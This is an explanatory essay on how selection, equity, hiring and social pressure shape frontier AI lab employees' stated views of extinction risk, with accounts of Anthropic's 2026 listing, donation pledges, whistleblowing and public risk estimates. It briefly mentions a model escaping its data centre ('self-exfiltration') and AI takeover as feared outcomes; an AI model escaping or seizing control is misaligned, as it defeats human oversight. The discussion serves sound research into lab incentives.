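The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who posts as leogao, describes a much less worried workforce. In the discussion under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Gao guessed that "the vast majority" of people at OpenAI don't take extinction risk from AI seriously, and that a majority probably don't really take human-level AI seriously either. Gao's guess is compatible with what Sun heard. If a fifth of a lab's staff were researchers, and a quarter of them put the risk at 10% or more, the belief would be common in Sun's conversations but confined to 5% of the company.

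The essay argues that a company could risk ending the world even if every employee were a decent person. A company that followed only its financial interests would accept some chance of extinction to avoid losing market share, because the end of the world is no worse for it financially than bankruptcy. The essay suggests several ways this could happen without anyone planning it, and Gao compared them with what happens at OpenAI.

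| Suggested mechanism | Gao's view of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The company hires people who think the risk is acceptable | Selection is "very real": many worried people refuse to join, and others leave, largely because of stress |
| Dissenters lose their jobs | Rare, with one complicated case; worried people more often feel sidelined and quit |
| Teams can't piece together the danger because they don't share information | Probably not a big factor so far |
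| Promotions and resources go to work that helps the business | True, and it affects what safety researchers choose to study |

Gao wrote that an alignment project gets a huge boost if it makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. As a result, much of the work described as alignment concerns the present model rather than the far more powerful future models that people worry about. A researcher who spends three years fixing product faults, and mostly succeeds, may come to think alignment is going well.

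Another commenter was baffled that people who work together every day could disagree so widely about extinction, and asked whether the labs enforce a taboo against discussing it. Gao thought no taboo was needed, because most people at any company care more about their families, their pay and whether their colleagues are pleasant than about settling deep disagreements at work.

Someone replied that OpenAI isn't a normal company in this respect, because it once had many employees with strong views on safety. If they felt sidelined and left, and others like them stopped applying, the company has in effect filtered them out. Both accounts imply that selection and attrition have made OpenAI's staff calmer. They differ on whether the company is responsible, which matters for judging OpenAI but not for estimating how much of the gap comes from influence.

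Another commenter pointed out that employees often think their company's survival lowers the risk, because it would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. That may be a sensible view at any one lab, but the commenter worried that people at so many labs hold it, since they can't all work for the most responsible one.

### Groupthink or open disagreement?

These accounts show little sign of the self-censorship or the illusion of unanimity that Janis found in groupthink. A lab researcher told Field and colleagues that even coworkers who don't believe in human-level AI join discussions about it. Gao publicly criticized OpenAI while working there.

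But people who keep their doubts from colleagues may also be less willing to give interviews, and 157 of the 182 researchers whom Field and colleagues invited didn't take part. Most of those who did said their colleagues held views like their own. They may be right, since labs and applicants choose each other, or they may be assuming agreement that nobody has checked. Sun also thinks it matters that many people in AI live in insular communities. Her interviewer on 80,000 Hours described them as often living together, reading the same books and going to the same parties. People in such a community could disagree about the chance of extinction and still share assumptions they never discuss, such as the belief that someone will inevitably build superintelligence.

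Leaders can also conform to their staff, the reverse of the usual direction in Bénabou's model. Good AI researchers are scarce, and Sun suggests that an executive who cares little about safety might pretend to care to recruit them. Leaders who talk openly about the dangers may therefore be following their staff's opinions as much as shaping them.

The accounts suggest that voicing a worry at a lab is easier than getting resources to act on it. An employee who can speak freely has less reason to change their mind under pressure, but may still leave if they feel sidelined.

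### Differences between labs and teams

Field and colleagues didn't reveal which lab each participant worked for, so their interviews can't show whether Anthropic's staff talk about risk differently from Meta's. Companies' written policies do differ. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and eight of them got 10% or less for building awareness of risk into daily work. Commitments to let staff speak up varied widely, with Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, arguably making the strongest. These scores measure what companies have promised, which may not match how openly their staff discuss risk in practice.

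Differences within a lab may be just as large. Gao says OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year, and recruits from Google and Amazon cluster together and keep their old employers' habits. If so, a new engineer conforms to the small group of people they work with, whose views may be very different from the founders'.

Country may matter too. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money", and others who knew Chinese researchers reported widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion. If so, working on advanced AI isn't enough to make people expect one, and Silicon Valley's culture may partly explain why people there do. But this evidence is second-hand and dates from 2025. On a trip to China the following spring, Sun met AI researchers who spoke eagerly of building their own replacements, according to *notes on AI,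 labor, and China*.

### Do safety staff have a culture of their own?

Safety researchers seem to have their own social world. Sun says "doomer" has become an insult among Silicon Valley's investors and startup founders, but less so at the labs, where many people hold the views it is used to mock. Qureshi, who interviewed Sun, concluded that technical safety work is better protected from the stigma, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. Safety researchers also have their own organisations and funding. Someone on a lab's safety team can therefore get approval from people outside the company, which should make it easier to disagree with colleagues. That approval may also depend on taking the danger seriously, which gives them a reason to stay worried.

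Safety experts don't all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 of them, found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected, and more division than an outsider might infer. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer recounts a similar disagreement he saw at a safety event in October 2026. A working group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One member refused to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The rest were sceptical too, but they evidently had different dangers in mind, since their conditions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

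Safety teams can also shrink quickly. Fortune (2024) reported in August an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that nearly half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks had left within several months. Such departures hardly change a lab's average risk estimate. In the earlier example of a lab with nine developers for every safety researcher, losing half the safety researchers would lower the average only from 7% to about 6.5%. But the remaining developers would have half as many worried colleagues to talk to, so the departures could change their views more than they directly change the average.

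### Pressure on academics

The clearest reports of people keeping quiet are about universities. The PhD student who feared that academics would call such talk the work of "a crackpot" also said that the same ideas circulate freely in Silicon Valley. A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture and "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Peer review rewards people for finding faults in claims, and predictions about technology that doesn't exist yet are easy to criticize.

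Conitzer traces this caution to the "AI winters", periods when researchers had a bad reputation for promising far more than they could deliver. At a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, Conitzer and other academics were wary of the futurists, one of whom opened a conversation by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen. A habit of asking for present-day results protected the field from embarrassment for years. It also gives academics a reason to dismiss a forecast that might be right, because wrongly predicting a breakthrough looks more foolish than wrongly doubting one along with many others.

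People in other jobs outside the labs feel similar pressure. Sun told 80,000 Hours that believing in extinction risk is low-status in journalism and policy, where people who do may be mocked or suspected of shilling for the AI companies. This gives the outsiders who most often explain AI risk to the public a professional reason to play it down.

These pressures may affect what academics say more than what they think. Academics did not dismiss the risk when they answered AI Impacts' survey privately. If academics play down their worries in public while lab researchers discuss theirs freely, comparing public statements would make lab staff look more worried than academics and hide any calming effect of working at a lab.

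Academic culture has been changing, partly because AI can now do much of what was once speculative. In 2026 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement, which Field takes as a sign that the topic is getting more attention. Conitzer still finds academics somewhat more cautious than others, but says that people no longer divide into clear groups as they did in 2017. Some academics say that AI will surely surpass humans at every cognitive task soon, but they don't seem to have changed how they live.

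The labs also influence universities. A friend of Sun's, a PhD student in AI at Berkeley, said that about half of their cohort had decided to finish early to take lab jobs and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get hired. Such students may start adopting a lab's outlook years before they join one. Researchers who first asked recruits for their risk estimates on the day they signed a contract would mistake that change for selection, although the prospect of the job had caused it.

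## Pay, equity and hiring at the labs

Frontier AI labs pay employees partly in shares. By late 2026 some early employees probably held shares worth more than a professor earns in a lifetime, which gives them a financial interest in their lab that few outsiders have. Anthropic tries to screen out applicants who care too much about the money.

### The listings and the autumn sell-off

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have a right to but don't yet own, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). In May investors had valued it at $965 billion.

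Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that investors were selling AI shares at the time, partly because they doubted that spending on AI would pay off quickly enough. By 25 November, Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens* (Sunil, 2026). The shares soon recovered. The later prices in the table come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026).

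| Date | Share price | Value of a grant worth $2.4 million at the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $2.4 million |
| First day's close, 19 November | $97.17 | $2.8 million |
| Low point, the following week | $73.85 | $2.1 million |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $3.1 million |
| During trading, 2 December | $112.71 | $3.3 million |

An employee with this grant was $1.1 million richer on 2 December than at the low point about a week earlier, although little had happened in that time to make AI safer or more dangerous. If lab staff resemble the Google employees who bet more optimistically when their company's shares were rising, their confidence in Anthropic may have risen too.

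OpenAI is still private, so its staff can't sell their shares on an exchange. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, when its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By September it was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, but Nolan wrote that the date had slipped towards 2027, and in late November Reuters described a listing next year as only a possibility. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can sell their shares on an exchange, but AI models are only part of what those companies sell, so bad news about one model should cost these staff less.

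### What staff hold and when they can sell

Figures for individual equity grants are rough. In an online discussion a few years ago, one commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. Another, writing after Carlsmith's move, estimated that Anthropic offered similar staff about $550,000.

Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme for giving away their shares, and that TechCrunch estimates their pledges at about $23 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives the company's headcount as 5,300, which makes the average pledge nearly $9 million per participant. A few hundred early employees may account for most of the total, so the typical participant has probably pledged much less.

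Share grants at technology companies commonly vest over four years. After a listing, employees may also have to wait before selling shares they already own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), Anthropic's filing allows current and former staff, along with some directors and consultants, to sell up to 316 million shares from about the first day of trading, but no more than 10% of the group's restricted shares. Smaller releases follow over the next two and a half months. Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell everything, and the founders up to a year.

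Before the listing, staff could sell shares only when the company arranged it. One Anthropic employee wrote that many colleagues who sold used the proceeds to exercise options, buying more Anthropic shares at a low price set earlier, partly for tax reasons and partly to have more to give away later. Selling some shares therefore left them more dependent on the company's success.

Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Once they can, it will be easier to leave for both worried staff who stayed for the money and contented staff who want to retire. Those departures alone could make a survey of Anthropic's employees next summer differ from one taken now.

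### What a shareholder has reason to believe

An employee's belief that AI is safe doesn't raise the lab's share price. But employees with equity can enjoy expecting to be rich while they wait to sell, and a few of them make decisions that affect the price. Not all the beliefs that help them keep this expectation support a low estimate of AI risk.

| Belief | What it implies for the shares | What it implies for the risk estimate |
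|---|---|---|
| AI will soon do most research | Much higher value | Higher, other things equal |
| Our safety methods are good enough to continue | Higher value | Lower |
| Our lab must halt, even if nobody else does | Much lower value | Higher |
| All the labs must slow down together | Unclear: slower growth, but no rival gets ahead | Higher |
| AI may kill everyone some day | Little change, unless it leads to a halt | Higher |

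If everyone dies, a shareholder ends up no worse off than someone who kept their savings in cash. So holding shares gives people little financial reason to deny that extinction is possible, but it does give them a reason to deny that the company should stop because of that risk. Equity should therefore distort judgments about whether the company can release a model more than estimates of the chance of extinction.

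Anthropic's plans tie its share price to the first belief. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a business plan that depends on recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. An employee who decided that recursive self-improvement was too dangerous to attempt would be rejecting the plan that supports the value of their shares. On the same reading, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, which is the kind of slowdown that costs its shareholders least.

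### One evaluator inside, one outside

Suppose a lab pays someone who tests its models for danger $300,000 a year in cash, plus shares worth $2.4 million that vest over four years. Someone doing similar work at a nonprofit earns $200,000 a year and gets no shares. After two years, the lab's evaluator finds something that might justify stopping work on a new model. Stopping would halve the share price.

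If the company halts, the lab's evaluator loses $1.2 million, which is four years of their salary and six years of the nonprofit evaluator's. The nonprofit evaluator would have lost no shares by reporting the same result, but they might worry that the lab wouldn't give them access to its next model.

The report may not change the decision. If it makes a halt 10 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is $120,000. For an engineer with the same shares whose complaint makes a halt 0.01 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is $120. A financial motive to play down a particular danger is therefore strongest among evaluators and executives, because their opinions are more likely to affect the decision.

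By contrast, an employee who resigns loses the unvested $1.2 million, no matter how little influence they have. Some people do give up the money, as Coxon did by leaving Anthropic before vesting.

### The exchange under Carlsmith's post

At Anthropic, Carlsmith helps design the character of the Claude models. A critic asked in the comments why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity. The critic argued that someone in that role should make sure they won't lose huge sums if their own work suggests that further training or release is unsafe.

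Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and divided it into two problems. Shares could bias a person's judgment of the evidence, or a person could judge the evidence correctly and still want what was best for shareholders. Refusing the shares would only partly solve both, because an employee who annoys people also risks their cash salary. In favor of taking the shares, Carlsmith listed the good that donations could do, along with private benefits such as security, freedom to choose future work, and money for family. Carlsmith planned to take the shares, live in a way that made it affordable to leave or to see them lose their value, and reconsider after learning more about the job.

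An Anthropic employee with shares, the one who blamed social pressure more than money for their biases, answered more confidently. They said they didn't notice their shares affecting their judgment at all when they argued inside the company for things that would cost it money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed, and said readers were entitled not to believe them.

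The experiments on hired advisers support the reply, since those advisers knew about their bias but greatly underestimated it, though this doesn't show that this employee is wrong. The employee had seriously considered committing all their shares to charity or never taking possession of them, mostly to show outsiders that at least one employee had no such stake. Another commenter accepted that friends and colleagues might distort judgment more than money, but concluded that Carlsmith should refuse the shares and also have a plan for resisting colleagues' influence.

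The commenters also disagreed about whether owning shares makes a person's warnings more credible. It should, because a shareholder who calls for caution is arguing against their own interest. One participant thought this works only inside the company, where a speaker can tell colleagues that they all stand to lose. Outsiders often assume that talk of extinction is good for business, so they may not see that the speaker has anything to lose.

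### Paying evaluators in cash

The same critic had proposed that labs pay the people who evaluate risk in cash instead of shares. The objections mostly concern who would count as an evaluator and how much they would earn.

One of the first objections to replacing employees' shares with cash was the cost. If a thousand employees each received about $600,000 a year in shares, paying that amount in cash would cost about $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk. Replacing shares for a hundred evaluators would cost about $60 million a year, and by Mowshowitz's count Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before its listing.

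The company would also face the harder problem of defining exactly who evaluates risk, who makes the final decision on a release, and how much other employees can contribute. An engineer who moved to evaluation would have to accept a different pay arrangement, which might discourage the move. One commenter thought labs should define these roles anyway.

Carlsmith asked whether the cash would match the shares it replaced. If evaluators gave up their shares without matching cash, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, which would put off strong researchers who care about both safety and money. Replacing shares with cash would also change who applied. If share grants attract optimists, as Oyer and Schaefer suggested, paying in cash might produce a more sceptical team before it changed anyone's mind.

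Paying evaluators in cash also wouldn't address the shares they already own, which many Anthropic staff can't sell until spring. It would also leave out executives, who usually have the largest holdings and make the final decisions.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust with "financially disinterested" trustees chooses most of the company's board, and directors must balance profit against the company's public mission. Requiring trustees to be financially disinterested follows the same idea as paying evaluators in cash rather than shares. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees, who hold shares, can together overrule the trust.

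### Do donation pledges weaken the incentive?

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a portion worth $112 billion at the offer price. They would still have about $4 billion each at stake, on average. They can also withdraw the pledges, which the company describes as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted in Canelakes).

Employees can make binding pledges of their shares, and one commenter under Carlsmith's post had pledged half of theirs. The company then adds shares of its own. According to that commenter, it adds three shares for each one pledged by relatively early employees, on up to half of their holding, and one share for each one pledged by later employees, on up to a quarter. The table applies these terms to a holding worth $2.4 million.

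| Employee | Keeps | Charities receive | Total loss if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $2.4 million | Nothing | $1.2 million |
| Later employee, full matched pledge | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Early employee, full matched pledge | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | $3.0 million |

The early employee personally loses $600,000, half of what they would lose without the pledge, but charities lose another $2.4 million. For someone who cares as much about those charities as about their own wealth, the pledge more than doubles the loss from a fall in the share price.

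A pledge to donate weakens greed as a motive for wanting the company to do well, but it can strengthen the wish to fund good causes. Motivated reasoning needs a justification, as Kunda argued, and generosity is an excellent one. An employee might be embarrassed to oppose a halt because it would make them poorer, but opposing it because fewer children would get malaria treatment sounds reasonable.

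The company's charitable fund has a similar effect on a larger scale. It began with 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. According to Canelakes, the board could make the first addition at about $124.50 a share, 10% above the price on 2 December.

A charity could avoid most of this problem by selling donated shares soon after receiving them, because its money would no longer depend on the share price. According to Pollard, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early backers of Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. If the nonprofit kept the shares, its budget still depends on Anthropic's success.

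### The culture interview

Every candidate for a job at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee the company has nominated to conduct it. One candidate told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* that they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Other candidates remembered a more general question about trading revenue for safety, perhaps because interviewers choose from suggested questions instead of reading a script.

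The interview question seems fairly new. Two former employees said it wasn't asked in their time, and candidates mention it in anonymous posts from 2025. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has doubted whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

Candidates have a reason to give the answer the company wants. One wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had honestly said they wouldn't be happy, and that "the interviewer didn't seem to like that answer." The interviewer may have objected to the reasoning rather than the honesty, and the candidate didn't mention in the post whether the company made an offer. But if the company rejects people for such answers, it will lose some candid applicants and hire some who are better at hiding their feelings.

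The question works less well the more applicants prepare for it. Suppose 40% of applicants would truly accept losing their shares for the sake of safety, and 95% of them give a convincing answer. If 30% of the others also sound convincing, 68% of those who pass are sincere. But if everyone has heard about the question and 80% of the others sound convincing, only 44% of those who pass are sincere, barely more than the 40% among all applicants. The second case may be closer to the truth by now. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates at the top AI companies pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and the question has been in the news.

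Even a sincere answer reveals little about a person's risk estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both promise to give up their shares in an emergency, though only the second expects that they may have to. The interview could therefore select staff who agree that safety comes before money but disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. It may also make them more alike in other ways, as Schneider's model predicts.

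Pay might be a better test of conviction than words. If Anthropic's recruits cared more about safety than OpenAI's did, they should accept less money to work there. In a separate online discussion, one person argued that the two companies pay about the same, so safety must matter little to most of Anthropic's staff. The same person then countered that Anthropic may have to hire from a smaller pool of people who care about safety, and the higher pay needed to attract them could offset the pay cut they would otherwise accept. Someone else doubted this, because SpaceX also wants people who believe in its mission, and they put up with poor working conditions. Similar pay is therefore weak evidence of how much staff care about safety. Anthropic also doesn't negotiate its offers, so nobody can see how little a committed recruit would have accepted.

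### What 80,000 Hours tells applicants

Career advice affects who applies to frontier labs. 80,000 Hours, whose readers often worry about AI, updated its guidance on working at these labs in 2024. It recommended considering jobs that specifically reduce catastrophic risk, such as alignment research and security. It advised against most other jobs at the labs unless the applicant greatly trusted the company's leaders, and it preferred companies that acknowledge the danger.

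If worried people followed this advice, more of them would work on safety teams and at labs such as Anthropic, and fewer would work as developers or salespeople. One would expect these patterns if people join to reduce the danger. The advice can explain only part of any gap, since many recruits have probably never read it.

80,000 Hours also rejected a common reason for taking a harmful job, that someone else would do it anyway. Being offered the job suggests that the applicant would do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. An applicant who accepts this objection loses one of the easiest ways to feel comfortable working at a lab while believing that AI is very dangerous.

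80,000 Hours also warned that lab employees are selected for believing in their company's decisions, so applicants who rely on employees' views will get a biased picture. Some people it consulted advised against joining at all, because recruits may change their minds for reasons they wouldn't endorse. 80,000 Hours thought a complete reversal of views was unlikely at the leading labs, which are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. It recommended that people who do join keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company and be financially ready to quit.

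It also suggested that the jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. That is sensible, but applicants have to judge their own sensitivity, and people who are easily influenced may be less likely to notice that they are.

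## What staff believe and what they say in public

Candidates for a job at Anthropic have a reason to tell the interviewer what the company wants to hear. Lab employees face a similar choice when they speak in public, and outsiders know their views mainly from those statements. If employees regularly understate or overstate their views, comparing public statements will mismeasure the gap between what insiders and outsiders believe.

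### Hiding a costly view

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants or thinks to avoid the consequences of telling the truth. Kuran used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part. When people hide a view, everybody hears it less often and underestimates how common it is, which makes voicing it seem even riskier. If one person then states the view openly, many others can follow.

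Suppose ten researchers at a lab privately think the risk is high, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. Two of them need one other person to speak first, and the other eight need two, three, four and so on, up to nine. At first nobody speaks. Then one of the first two resigns and, no longer needing anyone else to go first, says publicly that the risk is high. The other researcher who was waiting for one person then speaks, followed by the one who was waiting for two, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

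Now suppose that the researcher who was waiting for two people to speak wants to hear from three. The chain stops after two statements. An outsider would count ten worried researchers in the first case and two in the second, although there are ten in both. So a sudden increase in warnings doesn't mean that anybody has become more worried, and many people at a lab may be worried even when few of them say so.

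Staff can also hide that they aren't worried. At a lab whose chief executive warns of catastrophe, an engineer who puts the risk at 1% may prefer not to say so. Whether staff sound calmer or more alarmed in public than they are therefore depends on which view is harder to express, and to whom.

### Contracts, shares and the law

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares, which employees normally keep when they resign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. OpenAI later dropped these terms, but while they applied, one could conclude little from a former employee's silence.

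The terms became public in May 2024, and the open letter by lab employees followed about two weeks later. Whistleblowers Blog counted eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind among its thirteen signatories. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the dangers that worried them weren't yet regulated. TechRepublic lists the letter's four demands:

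- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators or independent organisations
- a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets
- no retaliation against whistleblowers

Much of the information employees would need to explain a warning is confidential but not a trade secret. Saunders distinguishes the two in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A trade secret is information that could help a competitor copy the company's systems. Confidential information is anything about the company that isn't public, including internal discussions and safety measures that give it no competitive advantage. An employee bound by a broad confidentiality agreement can tell the public "I think the risk is above 10%" but may not be able to describe the test result that convinced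 them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses the letter's complaint about legal but dangerous activity, because it protects some employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken the law. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and it protects reports to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but not to newspapers.

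### Why staff keep quiet when they could speak

Most of the reasons staff give for keeping quiet have little to do with contracts. In an online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said that large companies let employees speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only if they trust them to avoid embarrassing headlines. Someone who causes trouble probably won't lose their job, but may not be allowed to speak publicly again. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. Speakers learn to put alarming ideas in jargon, such as "self-exfiltration" for a model escaping from the data centre.

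The researcher was more concerned about losing influence. If safety staff embarrass the company in public, its leaders may start to see them as troublemakers and stop listening to them on important decisions. The researcher thought a worried employee could do more good by writing an internal memo or speaking frankly in the company's chat channels. The researcher also said that people should assume anyone representing a large company to a large audience is holding something back, and that listeners might draw the wrong conclusions from the researcher's own interviews.

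A critic in the same discussion thought this did real harm, because most listeners hear safety researchers talk cheerfully about technical ideas and conclude that the scientists have things under control. If researchers thought the whole race was reckless and ought to stop, the critic wanted them to say so briefly whenever they appeared in public.

A former OpenAI researcher described something closer to what Kuran had in mind. The researcher felt a vague fear of speaking publicly while working there, and to a lesser extent at DeepMind, but in hindsight could often find nothing specific to be afraid of. At one point they hardly minded whether they left OpenAI, but they were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them. They came to think that few people in such organisations act on their own views and that most watch what everyone else does.

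These accounts come from a few people, all of them worried about AI, and we don't have similar accounts from colleagues who are calm about it but don't say so. But the people we do have accounts from consistently describe worried staff as sounding less alarmed in front of a large audience than they are.

### From the July statement to the autumn

Voicing concern became much easier for staff in 2026. That July, the statement *Pacing the Frontier* warned of a "real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, though it didn't mention extinction. The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, and Nolan later put the total above 1,300. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so most employees who signed were agreeing with their own leaders.

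Even so, nearly a quarter of the signatories on an earlier copy of the list withheld their names. Six of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter did the same, according to The Hill. The smaller share in 2026 may mean that speaking had become safer, but the comparison is weak because the 2024 letter criticised the companies, while the July statement had their leaders' support.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that he had been there for four months and that his first shares would have vested after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it do so later. He also thought that the company's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive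 and helped people justify continuing.

Evan Hubinger posted his agreement, with the estimate of more than 10% within a decade, less than 90 minutes after Coxon's first post. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, then wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recounts that five days after Coxon resigned, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to pace development without halting training.

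At the end of the month, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video testimonies by current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The employees said their fears were sincere and that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said nobody could tell whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or kill everyone.

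Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies and now helps run a nonprofit, told Reuters it was up to him and the rest of the field to be direct. He also rejected the companies' usual explanation for carrying on, that none can slow down unless the others do. He thinks they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that a company doing something very dangerous should simply slow down.

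In November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios anonymously that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright 2026) summarises the split and adds that some researchers still think humans will always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it becomes. These researchers rarely appear in the public testimony.

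### Did one resignation release hidden views?

Coxon had said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Several insiders then expressed fear in public, which seemed to fit what Kuran's theory predicts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, according to paddo, who thinks Coxon's post spread so widely because people still inside the labs confirmed it.

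But some of these views were already public. In an online discussion before Coxon's resignation, one participant had cited Hubinger as proof that somebody at Anthropic could talk openly about the danger and keep their job. Amodei and hundreds of others had signed the July statement under their own names. The resignation may have prompted Hubinger to give a number when he did, but he probably hadn't been afraid to give one before.

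The audience had also changed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million. Coxon's had 169 million within a week. Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime, which made them readier to listen to bad news about AI. Coxon also had publicity from the Wall Street Journal, which by paddo's account published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post.

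Lichtenberg describes two other kinds of cascade, in which people adopt a view instead of revealing one they already hold. In an availability cascade, a term from Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. In an information cascade, people ignore their own judgment and copy others, because so many others seem to know something. Both can spread a true claim as easily as a false one and can make agreement look wider than it is.

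Whether insiders formed their views independently matters to anyone counting their warnings, since a copied opinion adds no evidence to the original. Hubinger leads alignment research and is unlikely to have taken his view of extinction from a recent recruit who worked on training models. An engineer who started to worry the week everyone else was posting about it is more likely to have copied the view, but that engineer's public statement might look much the same as Hubinger's.

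### Does concern rise with seniority?

Marks's remark about senior employees, if true, would help distinguish between the explanations for the gap. Senior staff usually own the most shares, so if money made people discount the danger, they should be the calmest. They also see more inside information, which fits the idea that privileged access causes concern. Selection would fit too, because the most senior people at Anthropic are often the earliest employees, who joined a small company whose founders were worried about AI. According to Leo Gao, OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year, so most of its junior staff joined after AI had become a famous and lucrative industry.

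Marks gave no figures, though, and may have been describing what people say rather than what they think, in which case the pattern would show who feels free to talk. A senior researcher with a public reputation risks little by voicing fear, while a new engineer who hopes for promotion might feel the same fear and hide it.

Several employees gave Mills a different impression. They thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and feared that executives would put profits before safety. This could still fit with what Marks wrote, since Marks may have had senior researchers in mind, and employees may judge executives by the products they release. Employees can't tell from a release alone whether an executive puts the risk at 20% or 1%. An anonymous survey that recorded each person's rank and years at the company would do more to settle this than further statements from either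 side.

### What a typical employee thinks

| Speaker | Role when speaking | What they said | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Had just left Google | 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe | Not given |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% chance that AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| Samuel Marks, 2026 | Leads a safety team at Anthropic | AI "could" cause extinction or something similarly bad | Perhaps the next few years |
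| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Had just left Anthropic | "A strong chance" of ending humanity unless development slows soon | Near term |
| Neel Nanda, 2026 | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | At least a 10% chance of extinction | Not given |

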